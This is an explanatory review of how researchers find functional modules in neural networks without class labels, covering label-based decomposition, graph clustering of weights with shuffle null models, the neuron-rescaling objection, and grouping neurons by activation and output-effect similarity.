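# Finding Functional Modules in Neural Networks Without Class Labels

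## What a module is and what class labels used to supply

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It is made up of neurons, each of which multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. One widely used function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Training runs examples through the network and gradually changes the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A network that sorts inputs into categories is a classifier, and the category a person has assigned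 to an input, such as "ship" or "truck", is its class label.

Training of this kind does not require the network to divide its work among distinct parts. The network may do so anyway, and there are practical reasons to find out whether it has. Béna and Goodman (2025) point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that when a network has separable parts, damage to one need not make the whole network fail, and a critical point of failure is easier to spot. An engineer could also reuse a working part elsewhere.

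A unit is the smallest piece that a method groups. It is often a neuron, but it can also be a learned feature (a pattern of activation found by a second training procedure), an expert (one of many small parallel networks inside a larger one) or a rank-one piece of a weight matrix (the product of one column and one row). A module is a group of units hypothesized to do one separable job, and the hypothesis can turn out to be false.

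A partition assigns every unit to exactly one module. This makes it easy to count modules and compare partitions, but some units may serve more than one of the network's tasks. A neuron that detects edges is useful for recognising both ships and trucks, but a partition has to put it in a single module.

### Structure and function

"Module" has two easily confused meanings. Structurally, a module is a set of units that are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses this criterion. Functionally, a module is a set of units that does one job. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes functional modularity as the extent to which a sub-network can do a sub-task independently.

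The structural property is easy to measure. The usual quantity is Q, the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share one would expect if the connections were random:

$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{ij}(A_{ij}-P_{ij})\,\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

Here $M$ is the number of connections, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $i$ connects to unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of that connection after a shuffle that keeps each unit's number of connections the same. The last factor is 1 when the two units belong to the same module and 0 otherwise. For two modules of equal size, fully connected inside and with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, the share of connections inside modules is $1/(1+p)$. The expected share after the shuffle is one half, so $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$. $Q$ falls from 0.5 when there are no connections between the modules ($p = 0$) to 0 when all the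 possible ones are present ($p = 1$).

Béna and Goodman built this network to test whether dividing a network's structure also divides its function. Each module is a small recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back into each other over several time steps) and receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). The task is very well suited to a division of labour, because each module can learn to read its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

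To measure specialisation, they froze the trained network and trained a separate small network to read each digit from one module's activations. They rescaled the accuracies so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, then subtracted the score for the other digit from the score for the module's own digit. For example, if guessing gives 10% accuracy and the small network reads the module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 19%, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the module's specialisation is 0.8. Two other measures, one based on switching modules off and one on correlations between activations, showed the same trend.

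Specialisation was weak even with Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. In earlier experiments with larger modules, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) found that a Q of 0.35 is compatible with little or no specialisation. A graph that looks strongly divided can still have plenty of connections for its two halves to share work. With 25 neurons per module, as in the 2025 study, a Q of about 0.41 corresponds to $p = 0.1$, which leaves about 62 connections in each direction for a message that needs one bit.

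The modules also specialised less when the two digits tended to be equal, and more when neurons or cross-connections were scarce. In networks with many cross-connections, specialisation changed within a single run, collapsing as soon as the modules began to exchange signals. So whether a group of units "does one job" can depend on the data and on when it is measured, as well as on the wiring.

Functional modularity can also arise without structural modularity. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) compares networks that differ in their loss and in their wiring. One particular loss produced functional modularity in a network with all-to-all connections. Physically separate experts did even better. The fully connected network had developed strong inhibitory weights that served only to cancel activity from its other parts, which separate experts never receive. Béna and Goodman note that they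 measured only the two groups they had wired as modules, so they could have missed specialised groups spread across both.

### Two methods that start from labels

Class labels offer a more direct guide to function than wiring, which may be unreliable. *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) uses them to split a trained classifier into parts that can be reused and replaced, as programmers do with code. A network with $n$ classes becomes $n$ modules, each of which determines whether an input belongs to one particular class.

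The first step finds the connections used for one class, such as the digit 0. The method runs up to a thousand training images of 0 through the network and, for each image, sets to zero the connections into any inactive neuron. It stops early if fewer than a tenth of the connections into the output layer remain. The reduced network classifies every input as 0 because it can't recognise anything else. The second step therefore runs images of the other digits and restores some of the connections they use. The third step merges the nine other outputs into a single "not 0" output. To classify a new image, the method runs all ten modules in parallel. If exactly one module classifies the image as its own digit, the method chooses that digit. Otherwise, it chooses the digit with the highest probability.

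Pan and Rajan tested 16 small networks, with one to four hidden layers, on four image datasets of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothes. In 9 of the 16, the recombined modules were at least as accurate as the original network, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.01% across all of them. Combining modules from different networks reduced accuracy more. A classifier for the digits 0–9 and the letters A and B, assembled from the modules of two networks, reached 83.40% accuracy, compared with 91.45% for a network trained from scratch on the twelve classes.

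These modules overlap. Pan and Rajan measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for two modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones, and found averages from 0.40 to 0.75. One variant of the method cut the overlap to 0.14 or less in 14 of the 16 networks, and its accuracy fell to 22.93% on average. It still worked only in the other two networks, with accuracies of 96.27% and 83.84%, and there the overlap stayed near one half. Pan and Rajan attribute the failure to the order of the edits, which removed the connections needed to recognise the other classes.

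MODA, from *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), is designed to reduce the overlap during training by adding three terms to the loss, all computed from the activations in each layer. The method compares two inputs' activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the same neurons are active in the same proportions and 0 when the inputs share no active neurons.

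Intra-class affinity rewards similar activations for inputs of the same class, and its loss is 1 minus the average similarity within classes. Inter-class dispersion rewards different activations for inputs of different classes. Its published formula looks more complicated, but it reduces to the average similarity between classes. Compactness penalises the total amount of activation, so that neurons which contribute little fall silent. The full loss is

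$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha L_{\text{aff}} + \beta L_{\text{dis}} + \gamma L_{\text{com}}$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and the weightings are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3. After training, the module for a class consists of every neuron that is active on at least 90% of that class's training images. A neuron that passes this bar for several classes goes into several modules, so MODA does not produce a partition either.

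In the standard image network VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), a module contained on average 2.7% of the network's weights, and two modules shared 1.4%. Networks assembled from such modules without retraining scored 94.5%, against 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three layers but less than 0.15% in the last three, so the split into classes happens late in the network.

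### What the labels had settled

In both methods, class labels determine the number of modules (one per class), the inputs that define each module (those carrying its label), and the test of success (accuracy on that label). *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* lists choosing the number of modules as a standing difficulty when partitioning a network by its connections, because the number and sizes of the groups are not known beforehand. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) tests success by tabulating every module's accuracy on every class, which is impossible without labels. The module for class 0 scores 98.48% on its own class and about 44 to 45% on each of the others, on test sets where half the inputs belong to the class in question. Success means high accuracy on the table's diagonal and low accuracy elsewhere.

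Later papers extended the same method to other classifiers. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) applies the three steps to image networks and illustrates them with a four-class model split into four yes-or-no modules. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) opens with the question of whether one could add a language to a translation network without retraining the whole network. Even in that example, the languages are ready-made categories that suggest where to divide the network.

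Next-word prediction has no similarly convenient classes. Treating every word in the vocabulary as a class would give tens of thousands of modules, none of which would correspond to a job such as working out whom "she" refers to, which affects the choice of many different words. A network that predicts tomorrow's temperature outputs a number, and any division of the scale into classes would be arbitrary. A network that steers a robot outputs movements, and how good they are depends on what happens afterwards. Even when the answers fall into classes, as in modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 gives 2), the steps of the calculation need not correspond to those classes.

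Without class labels, the affinity and dispersion terms in MODA's loss are undefined, because both depend on knowing which inputs belong together. The compactness term still favours fewer active neurons, but it gives no information about how to group them. Ngo and colleagues tested MODA only on image classifiers and left Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to future work. They name sequential data and different activation functions as the obstacles, but solving both would not remove MODA's need for classes.

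### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

A claim about what a module does needs a test that does not depend on how the module was found. The basic test is ablation, which means switching off a group of units, or replacing their activations with something uninformative, and seeing what changes in the output. A module is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own.

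Suppose a network has two modules, A and B, and one of its tasks is to identify a digit. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The figures below are invented, and each row describes a different network.

| How the network names the digit | Accuracy with A off | Accuracy with B off | Module A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does it alone | 10% | 98% | necessary and sufficient |
| A and B can each do it | 98% | 98% | sufficient, not necessary |
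| A and B must cooperate | 10% | 10% | necessary, not sufficient |
| B does it alone | 98% | 10% | neither |

A researcher who switches off only A cannot distinguish the first row from the third, or the second from the fourth. In the second row, a researcher who switched off one module at a time would see no effect and might conclude that neither module had anything to do with digits. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brain injuries. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that single-lesion experiments can mislead about causes, including the widely trusted design in which damage to one area impairs one ability and damage to another area impairs a different one.

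The label-based methods mostly test sufficiency. When Ngo and colleagues assemble a network from a few MODA modules and measure its accuracy, they learn whether those modules can work without the rest of the network, but not whether they are necessary. A large module can pass this test easily, since the whole network is sufficient for everything it does. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, MODA's modules from another standard network, ResNet18, reached 89.37% accuracy when reassembled. But each module contained 98.2% of the network's weights on average, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

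### Where labels come back

A label-agnostic method finds modules without class or task labels, though a researcher may still use labels afterwards to evaluate the modules. In practice, labels can re-enter such a method at four points.

1. In the choice of inputs. Any method that relies on activations needs a set of inputs to record them on. If a researcher assembles that set from ten balanced categories, or from prompts sorted by topic, the categories shape which units are active together before any grouping starts.
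2. In training. A network trained as a classifier has had labels pressing on its weights throughout. An algorithm that groups its neurons blindly may recover classes because training put them there, and success on such a network is weak evidence about one trained on open-ended text. Some mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, train their experts without labels for the domain of each document.
3. In the number of modules. Asking a clustering algorithm for ten groups because the data has ten classes hands over one of the three decisions that labels used to make.
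4. In grading. All of Béna and Goodman's measures of specialisation require knowing which digit was in the image. That is legitimate as long as the grade stays at the end. It stops being legitimate when someone runs several settings and keeps the one with the best grade, because the labels have then helped to draw the boundaries. Ngo and colleagues, who make no claim to do without labels, chose their 90% threshold in just this way, by comparing accuracy and module size at five values.

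The third and fourth are the easiest to overlook because they may take up only a line in a description of the experimental settings.

Without labels, researchers have to replace each of the lost decisions, and they do so in a fairly fixed order. They first choose the units and a grouping signal, a measure of how strongly two units belong together, such as the weight of the connection between them or how often they are active on the same inputs. Alternatively, they train the network from the start so that groups form. They then decide how many modules there are and where each one ends, ideally by comparing the network with a null model, a randomised version that shows how modular a structureless network would look. Next, they use ablation to test whether each group functions as a whole. This test should come before asking whether the modules match any concept that a person would recognise.

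## Grouping neurons by their connections

The simplest signal for grouping neurons is the strength of the connections between them. Measuring it requires only the network's weights, so class labels can't affect the grouping through the choice of inputs. Labels may still have shaped the weights during training, as most of the networks in this line of work are image classifiers.

### From weights to a graph

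A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and many algorithms find communities in graphs, such as circles of friends in a social network. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) explains why most of these algorithms are poorly suited to neural networks. They look for groups of nodes with many edges between them, but two neurons in the same layer have no edge between them and are linked only through the layers on either side.

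Watanabe and colleagues grouped the neurons in each layer into communities whose members tend to connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. They first trained small networks with a penalty on the total absolute weight, which shrinks unneeded connections towards zero, and discarded every connection weaker than a threshold. The grouping algorithm then alternates between estimating the typical connections of each community and estimating the probability that each neuron belongs to it. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), tried the approach on a task made up of three independent problems. Each community it found belonged to only one of the three, but this is about the easiest case possible because the problems share nothing.

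In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) kept the connection strengths instead of applying a threshold. Each neuron in their graph is a node, including the input pixels and output scores, unless it has lost all its connections. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection between them, so a strongly inhibitory connection counts as much as a strongly excitatory one. The graph omits biases. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a node is a channel (the output of one filter), and the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights that link them.

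### The normalised cut

Take four input neurons and four output neurons, with these absolute weights (one row per input, one column per output):

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&1\\2&2&1&1\\1&1&2&2\\1&1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Inputs 1 and 2 connect strongly to outputs 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 connect strongly to outputs 3 and 4, which suggests two modules of four neurons each. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how good such a partition is. For each module $X_m$, it divides the weight of the edges that leave the module by the module's volume, which is the total degree of its neurons. A neuron's degree is the sum of its edge weights. The n-cut adds up these fractions over all $k$ modules:

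$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_m,\bar{X}_m)}{\text{vol}(X_m)}$$

Every neuron in the example has degree 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so each module has volume 24. Eight edges of weight 1 run between the modules, and each edge counts once for each module, so the n-cut is 8/24 + 8/24 = 0.67. A lower value means the modules are better separated, and 0 would mean there are no connections between them.

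Dividing the n-cut by the number of modules gives the average share of a module's edge weight that leads out of it, here one third. This average is easier to interpret than the n-cut, which grows with the number of modules. Dividing by volume also penalizes splitting off a single neuron as its own module, because a lone neuron has no internal edges, so its fraction is 1.

### Spectral clustering

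Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is too slow for any but tiny graphs, because the number of partitions explodes. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem and then rounds the answer. Instead of assigning each neuron $i$ to a module outright, it looks for a number $x_i$ for each neuron, such that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. The quantity to keep small is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i x_i^2}$$

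where $A_{ij}$ is the edge weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the degree of neuron $i$. The procedure used by Filan and colleagues has four steps.

1. Put the edge weights into a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the normalised Laplacian $D^{-1}(D-A)$. Its eigenvectors are the assignments of numbers at which the quantity above is stationary, and each eigenvalue is the value of that quantity.
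2. Take the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of modules the researcher wants.
3. Describe each neuron by the $k$ numbers that these eigenvectors assign to it, so that it becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes.

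In the example, the first eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and gives every neuron the same number, so it can't be used to separate modules. The second gives +1 to the neurons of one block and −1 to those of the other. Each of the eight edges between the blocks contributes 1 × 2² = 4 to the numerator, for a total of 32. The denominator is eight neurons times 6, or 48, so the eigenvalue is 0.67. K-means can easily separate the blocks because the neurons sit at just two points. The sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues is also a lower limit on the n-cut of any partition into $k$ modules. Here the sum is 0 + 0.67, which equals the n-cut of the two blocks, so no other split into two has a lower n-cut. In a real network the points form a cloud, and k-means can produce different groupings from different starting points. Filan and colleagues used 100 random starts instead of the usual 10 on their largest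 networks because the results were less stable.

### Why each shuffle needs its own clustering

A search for well-separated groups will always find some, even in random weights. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with a null model: 50 copies of the network, each with the weights randomly shuffled within every layer. Shuffling preserves the values of the weights, including the number of zeros. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the size and sparsity of its weights are unlikely to explain its structure.

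Each shuffled network has to go through spectral clustering again. Suppose one shuffle of the example produces the rows (2, 1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 1, 2), (2, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 2). This network is just as modular as the original. Its blocks are the odd-numbered and the even-numbered neurons, and clustering it again finds them and gives the same n-cut of 0.67. With the original boundaries, half of each module's weight would lead out of it and the n-cut would be 1.0, so the original network would wrongly look much more modular. Scoring the shuffles with the trained network's partition would compare the best partition of one graph with an arbitrary partition of another, and almost any network would pass the test.

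### What the shuffle tests found

The main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Some had dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. Filan and colleagues measured each network before and after pruning, which gradually set 90% of the weights to zero while training continued. They set the number of modules to 12, which was not based on the ten classes. The table below shows the results for digits, averaged over five networks per row. Each share is the n-cut divided by 12.

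| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Share of weight leaving a module (network / shuffles) | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% / 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, unpruned | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% / 86% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% / 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% / 77% | 5 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 69% / 72% | 3 of 5 |
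| L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% / 23% | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut of both the networks and their shuffles, since a sparse graph is easier to cut. Dropout widens the gap between the two, which is a little surprising because a neuron that can't rely on any single input might be expected to spread its connections widely. The L1 row shows how unreliable the comparison can be. A plausible reason is that a few large weights scattered among many tiny ones allow small groups of neurons to be separated by cutting very little weight. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in some L2 networks, where tiny disconnected groups brought the n-cut close to zero. They retrained those networks until this stopped happening, so the L2 figures leave out some runs.

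Convolutional networks gave less consistent results. After pruning, none of the 40 small ones had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 mostly failed too, except when training combined dropout with pruning. Six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet passed, each with a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

Two further experiments bear on whether the structure depends on classes. In the first, the network received two numbers and had to output the values of 512 polynomials in them, a task with no classes. All five plain networks beat their shuffles, both before pruning (9.81 against 10.19) and after (8.01 against 9.30). In the second, the networks had to memorise 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. The ten trained without dropout succeeded, and after pruning all ten beat their shuffles. Networks that received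 too many random images to memorise did not beat theirs. Clusterability seems to develop when a network learns something, even if what it learns, such as random noise, has no meaningful parts.

The results also depend on the number of modules. Tests with 4, 7 and 10 modules mostly agreed with those at 12, but with two modules none of the 40 networks beat its shuffles. The n-cuts at two modules were about 0.33, so only a sixth of the weight left a module. This is probably because splitting a layered network into an early half and a late half gives the lowest n-cut. That split cuts only one layer of connections, and shuffling the weights within that layer doesn't change their total. The clusters would then reflect only the order of the layers, which is already known.

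### More modular than a shuffle, but far from separate

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, asked for more than a difference from chance. They wanted modules that a researcher could study one at a time, which requires little interaction between them. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of squared weight that lies inside modules:

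$$C=\frac{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2\,I_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight between input neuron $i$ and output neuron $j$ of one layer, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if both are in the same module and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the eight strong connections contribute 8 × 4 = 32 and the eight weak ones contribute 8, so $C$ = 32/40 = 0.8. A random split into two equal modules would give 0.5 on average. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so the blocks contain four fifths of the squared weight but two thirds of the unsquared weight.

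Golechha and colleagues found the modules by adapting spectral clustering to a single weight matrix, grouping its rows and columns together, so the method cannot split the network between early and late layers. In an ordinarily trained image classifier, $C$ was about 0.6 with two modules and fell as the number of modules rose. If both modules are the same size, a $C$ of 0.6 means that connections inside modules are typically only about 1.2 times as strong as those between them. The worked example is much more modular, with connections inside modules twice as strong as those between them.

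They found the same in Pythia-70m, a small language model. With two modules $C$ was 0.601. With four it was 0.240, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance, and with eight it was 0.120 against 0.125. So beyond two modules the weights showed almost no block structure that this method could find. Even the 0.6 may be generous. The chance level of $1/k$ applies to random modules of equal size, whereas the algorithm searched for good ones, and a shuffled matrix clustered afresh might also exceed 0.5. Uneven modules raise the score too. In a matrix with no structure at all, putting 72% of the neurons in one module and 28% in the other gives 0.72² + 0.28², which is 0.6. (Golechha and colleagues went on to train networks with this measure as part of the loss, which raises it far above these values.)

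These results don't contradict Filan and colleagues. In the plain pruned digit networks, the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles is nearly ten times the standard deviation of the shuffles, so it is certainly not due to chance. But the gap is small, with 74% of the weight leaving each module in the trained networks and 77% in the shuffles. With hundreds of thousands of weights, the n-cut hardly varies from one shuffle to the next, so even a slight departure from randomness is easy to detect. ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, is the extreme case. Its n-cut of 4.125 is dozens of standard deviations below the shuffles' average of 4.185, yet the share of weight leaving a module is 34.4%, compared with 34.9% in the shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an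 absolute sense".

A shuffle test therefore shows that training has left some structure to look for, but not that each module can be studied in isolation. The share of weight crossing the module boundaries is more relevant to that question, though even a small share may be enough to carry important information, as in Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks.

More modular weights may not make the computation any simpler either. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, repeated the shuffle test on vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models. The n-cut of the unpruned network was 0.27 below the average of its shuffles. Pruning 70% of the weights increased the gap to 0.54, and pruning 90% increased it to 1.03. Much of the increase came from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights,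 the gap at 70% pruning was 0.33.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang then measured the smallest set of activations that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class. Pruning had raised the measured modularity of the weights up to fourfold, but these sets grew slightly, from an average of 15.0% of the activations in the unpruned network to between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. Zhang hypothesises that pruning removes weights from a computation that training had already organised in a non-modular way. The comparison relies on class labels, so it can't rule out simpler structure of some other kind.

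### The rescaling objection

Golechha and colleagues' result concerns how modular the weights are. A more basic objection is that the graph may not be well defined. ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 makes its activation three times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 3 then cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, but the graph has different edge weights.

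This rescaling can move a neuron from one module to another without changing what it passes on. Suppose a hidden neuron receives a weight of 2 from module A and sends a weight of 3 to module B, so its stronger tie is to B. After the rescaling, the incoming weight is 6 and the outgoing weight is 1, so its stronger tie is to A. For an input of 1, the neuron passes on 6 in both cases (2 × 3 and 6 × 1).

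Comparing the network with shuffled versions of itself doesn't remove the problem. Rescaling a few neurons gives some rows and columns of the weight matrices much larger values than others, and a shuffle scatters these large values over the whole layer. Rescaling therefore changes the n-cuts of the trained network and its shuffles by different amounts, so the comparison could give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

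Filan and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix. They worried that a network trained to be clusterable could lower its n-cut just by rescaling neurons, without becoming more modular "in any real sense". When they trained networks that way, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the square root of the summed squares of its incoming weights and bias was $\sqrt{2}$. They did this only for those networks, and ran the shuffle tests on ordinary networks without this rescaling. Multiplying every weight in the network by the same number does not change the n-cut, but rescaling neurons one at a time can change it. Golechha and colleagues do not discuss the issue, and their formula also uses the raw weights. The exact version of the objection does not apply to Watanabe and colleagues' networks because they use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function for which tripling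 the input does not triple the output.

Applying Filan and colleagues' rescaling before every measurement would give the same graph to networks that differ only in scale. The choice of rescaling would still be a convention, and an equally correct one could group a neuron differently. In the example with modules A and B, fixing the size of the incoming weight at $\sqrt{2}$ makes the outgoing weight 4.2 and puts the neuron with B, while fixing the outgoing weight at $\sqrt{2}$ makes the incoming weight 4.2 and puts it with A.

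### Attention heads in language models

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses a measure that does not depend on scale. Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, as well as ordinary neurons. They do not connect to each other directly. They read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. Wang scores how well a later component is placed to read what an earlier one writes:

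$$C=\frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

$W$ is now the matrix the earlier component uses to write, $R$ is the matrix the later one uses to read, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Doubling $W$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so rescaling a component doesn't change its score. But this also means that a component with negligible influence on the stream can score as high as an important one.

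If the two matrices had random orientations, $C^2$ would average exactly 1 divided by the length of the stream. Nearly all pairs of heads in an untrained network score close to this average, but in GPT-2 small 47% of the scores are significantly above it. As with the shuffle tests, too many scores are significant for significance to be much use in drawing boundaries. Wang therefore kept only the connections that were unusually strong compared with those between other trained heads the same number of layers apart, which left 1,051 of 28,512.

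Wang grouped the 144 heads with Louvain, an algorithm that moves nodes between groups for as long as this increases Q, the measure of structural modularity defined earlier. Besides the limit on how small a group Q can resolve, Louvain has trouble with layered networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) shows that it splits true modules into pieces and mistakes an input that feeds many neurons for a module, because its null model allows connections between any two nodes. This null model should fit attention heads better, since a head can write to heads in any later layer.

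Louvain found five groups, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the known induction heads, which let the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Wang tested this group by giving the model 128 random tokens (words or pieces of words) followed by an exact copy, and measuring how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of that improvement. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with as many heads in each layer as the group had, removed a median of 1.9%. Replacing only the five induction heads' outputs removed 60.8%.

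This is stronger evidence for a module than an n-cut, because it concerns what the model does and the grouping used no class labels. But Wang chose to test this group because its function was already known, and left the other four groups untested. The random sets are also an easy comparison, because they may not contain the induction heads. A harder comparison would keep the five induction heads and replace the other 25 heads with random ones, which would show whether the rest of the group belongs with them.

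## Grouping neurons by their activity and their effect on the output

Connections determine how neurons can influence each other, but how much they do so depends on the input. Another approach is to run inputs through the network and group neurons that behave alike, which requires no labels. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish two ways neurons can be alike. Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond to the same features of the input, and similar downstream if changing either one has the same effect on the network's output.

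Grouping neurons by upstream similarity (when they are active) and by downstream similarity (how they affect the output) can give different modules. For example, in a network that reads digits, neurons A and B might respond to loops, and C and D to tails, while A and C raise the score for 9, and B and D raise the score for 6. If loops and tails occur independently, upstream similarity gives the modules {A, B} and {C, D}, and downstream similarity gives {A, C} and {B, D}.

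### Four measures of similarity

Lange and colleagues used two measures of each kind, all of which compare two neurons, $i$ and $j$, in the same layer. The formulas below give the value for one input, and the measure is the absolute value of the average over all inputs. Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $\bar{h}_i$ is its average, $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, $y_c$ is the output score for class $c$, and $L$ is the loss.

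| Measure | Kind | Value for one input | High when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | $(h_i-\bar{h}_i)(h_j-\bar{h}_j)$ | the two activations rise and fall together |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | $\sum_p \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}$ | small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons |
| Last-layer sensitivity | downstream | $\sum_c \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}$ | small changes to the neurons affect the same output scores |
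| Loss Hessian | downstream | $\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}$ | the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the other |

Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is active exactly when another is silent counts as similar to it.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides the similarity of $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, where $S_{ii}$ is neuron $i$'s similarity to itself. Covariance then becomes the absolute correlation. Lange and colleagues introduced normalisation partly to stop a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result, but it also avoids the rescaling problem with grouping by weights. Tripling a neuron's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 triples its covariances and divides its last-layer sensitivities by 3, but the normalised measures stay the same.

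Unlike the upstream measures, the downstream measures use classes, because the network's outputs are class scores. A language model's outputs are scores for the next token, so no one would have to label the data.

### Turning similarities into modules

Lange and colleagues treated the similarities in a layer as the edge weights of a graph and looked for the partition with the highest Q. Q is now the share of total similarity that lies inside modules, minus the share expected from each neuron's total similarity to the others. In the example with loops and tails, suppose matching pairs have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0. On the upstream similarities, the upstream partition then has a Q of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the downstream partition has a Q of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

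The search starts with the whole layer as one group and splits it in two by the signs of an eigenvector's entries. It keeps splitting the pieces as long as Q rises. Then it repeatedly picks a random neuron and checks whether to move it to another module, sometimes accepting a slightly worse partition because that can lead to a better one later. The search determines the number of modules, which was rarely more than six in a layer of 64 neurons.

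Measuring similarity one pair at a time can miss relationships among larger groups. Suppose neurons A and B are each active on a random half of the inputs, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Every pair has zero covariance, even though any two determine the third. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist. They also doubt whether the chance level in Q, which comes from the study of random connections, is right for similarities.

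Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The basic network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a wider one had two layers of 256, and a deeper one had five layers of 64. They varied the strength of dropout and of the L1 and L2 penalties. They discarded networks with less than 80% accuracy, which removed 21 of the 270 in the first experiment. They also analysed 100 untrained networks of each shape.

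### Where the measures disagree

Lange and colleagues expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it raised Q more than either penalty did in the basic network, especially on the upstream measures. The number of modules barely changed, but the neurons inside each module became near-copies of one another. This may be because the next layer can still get the information when dropout switches off one copy. The duplication might also explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weights more clusterable. In that case, a higher score reflects spare copies rather than a division of labour. Dropout's effect was weaker but still present in the wider networks.

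For the main comparison, they grouped the neurons in the same layer of the same network using each of the eight measures, then scored how well each pair of partitions agreed. Upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The wider and deeper networks gave the same result.

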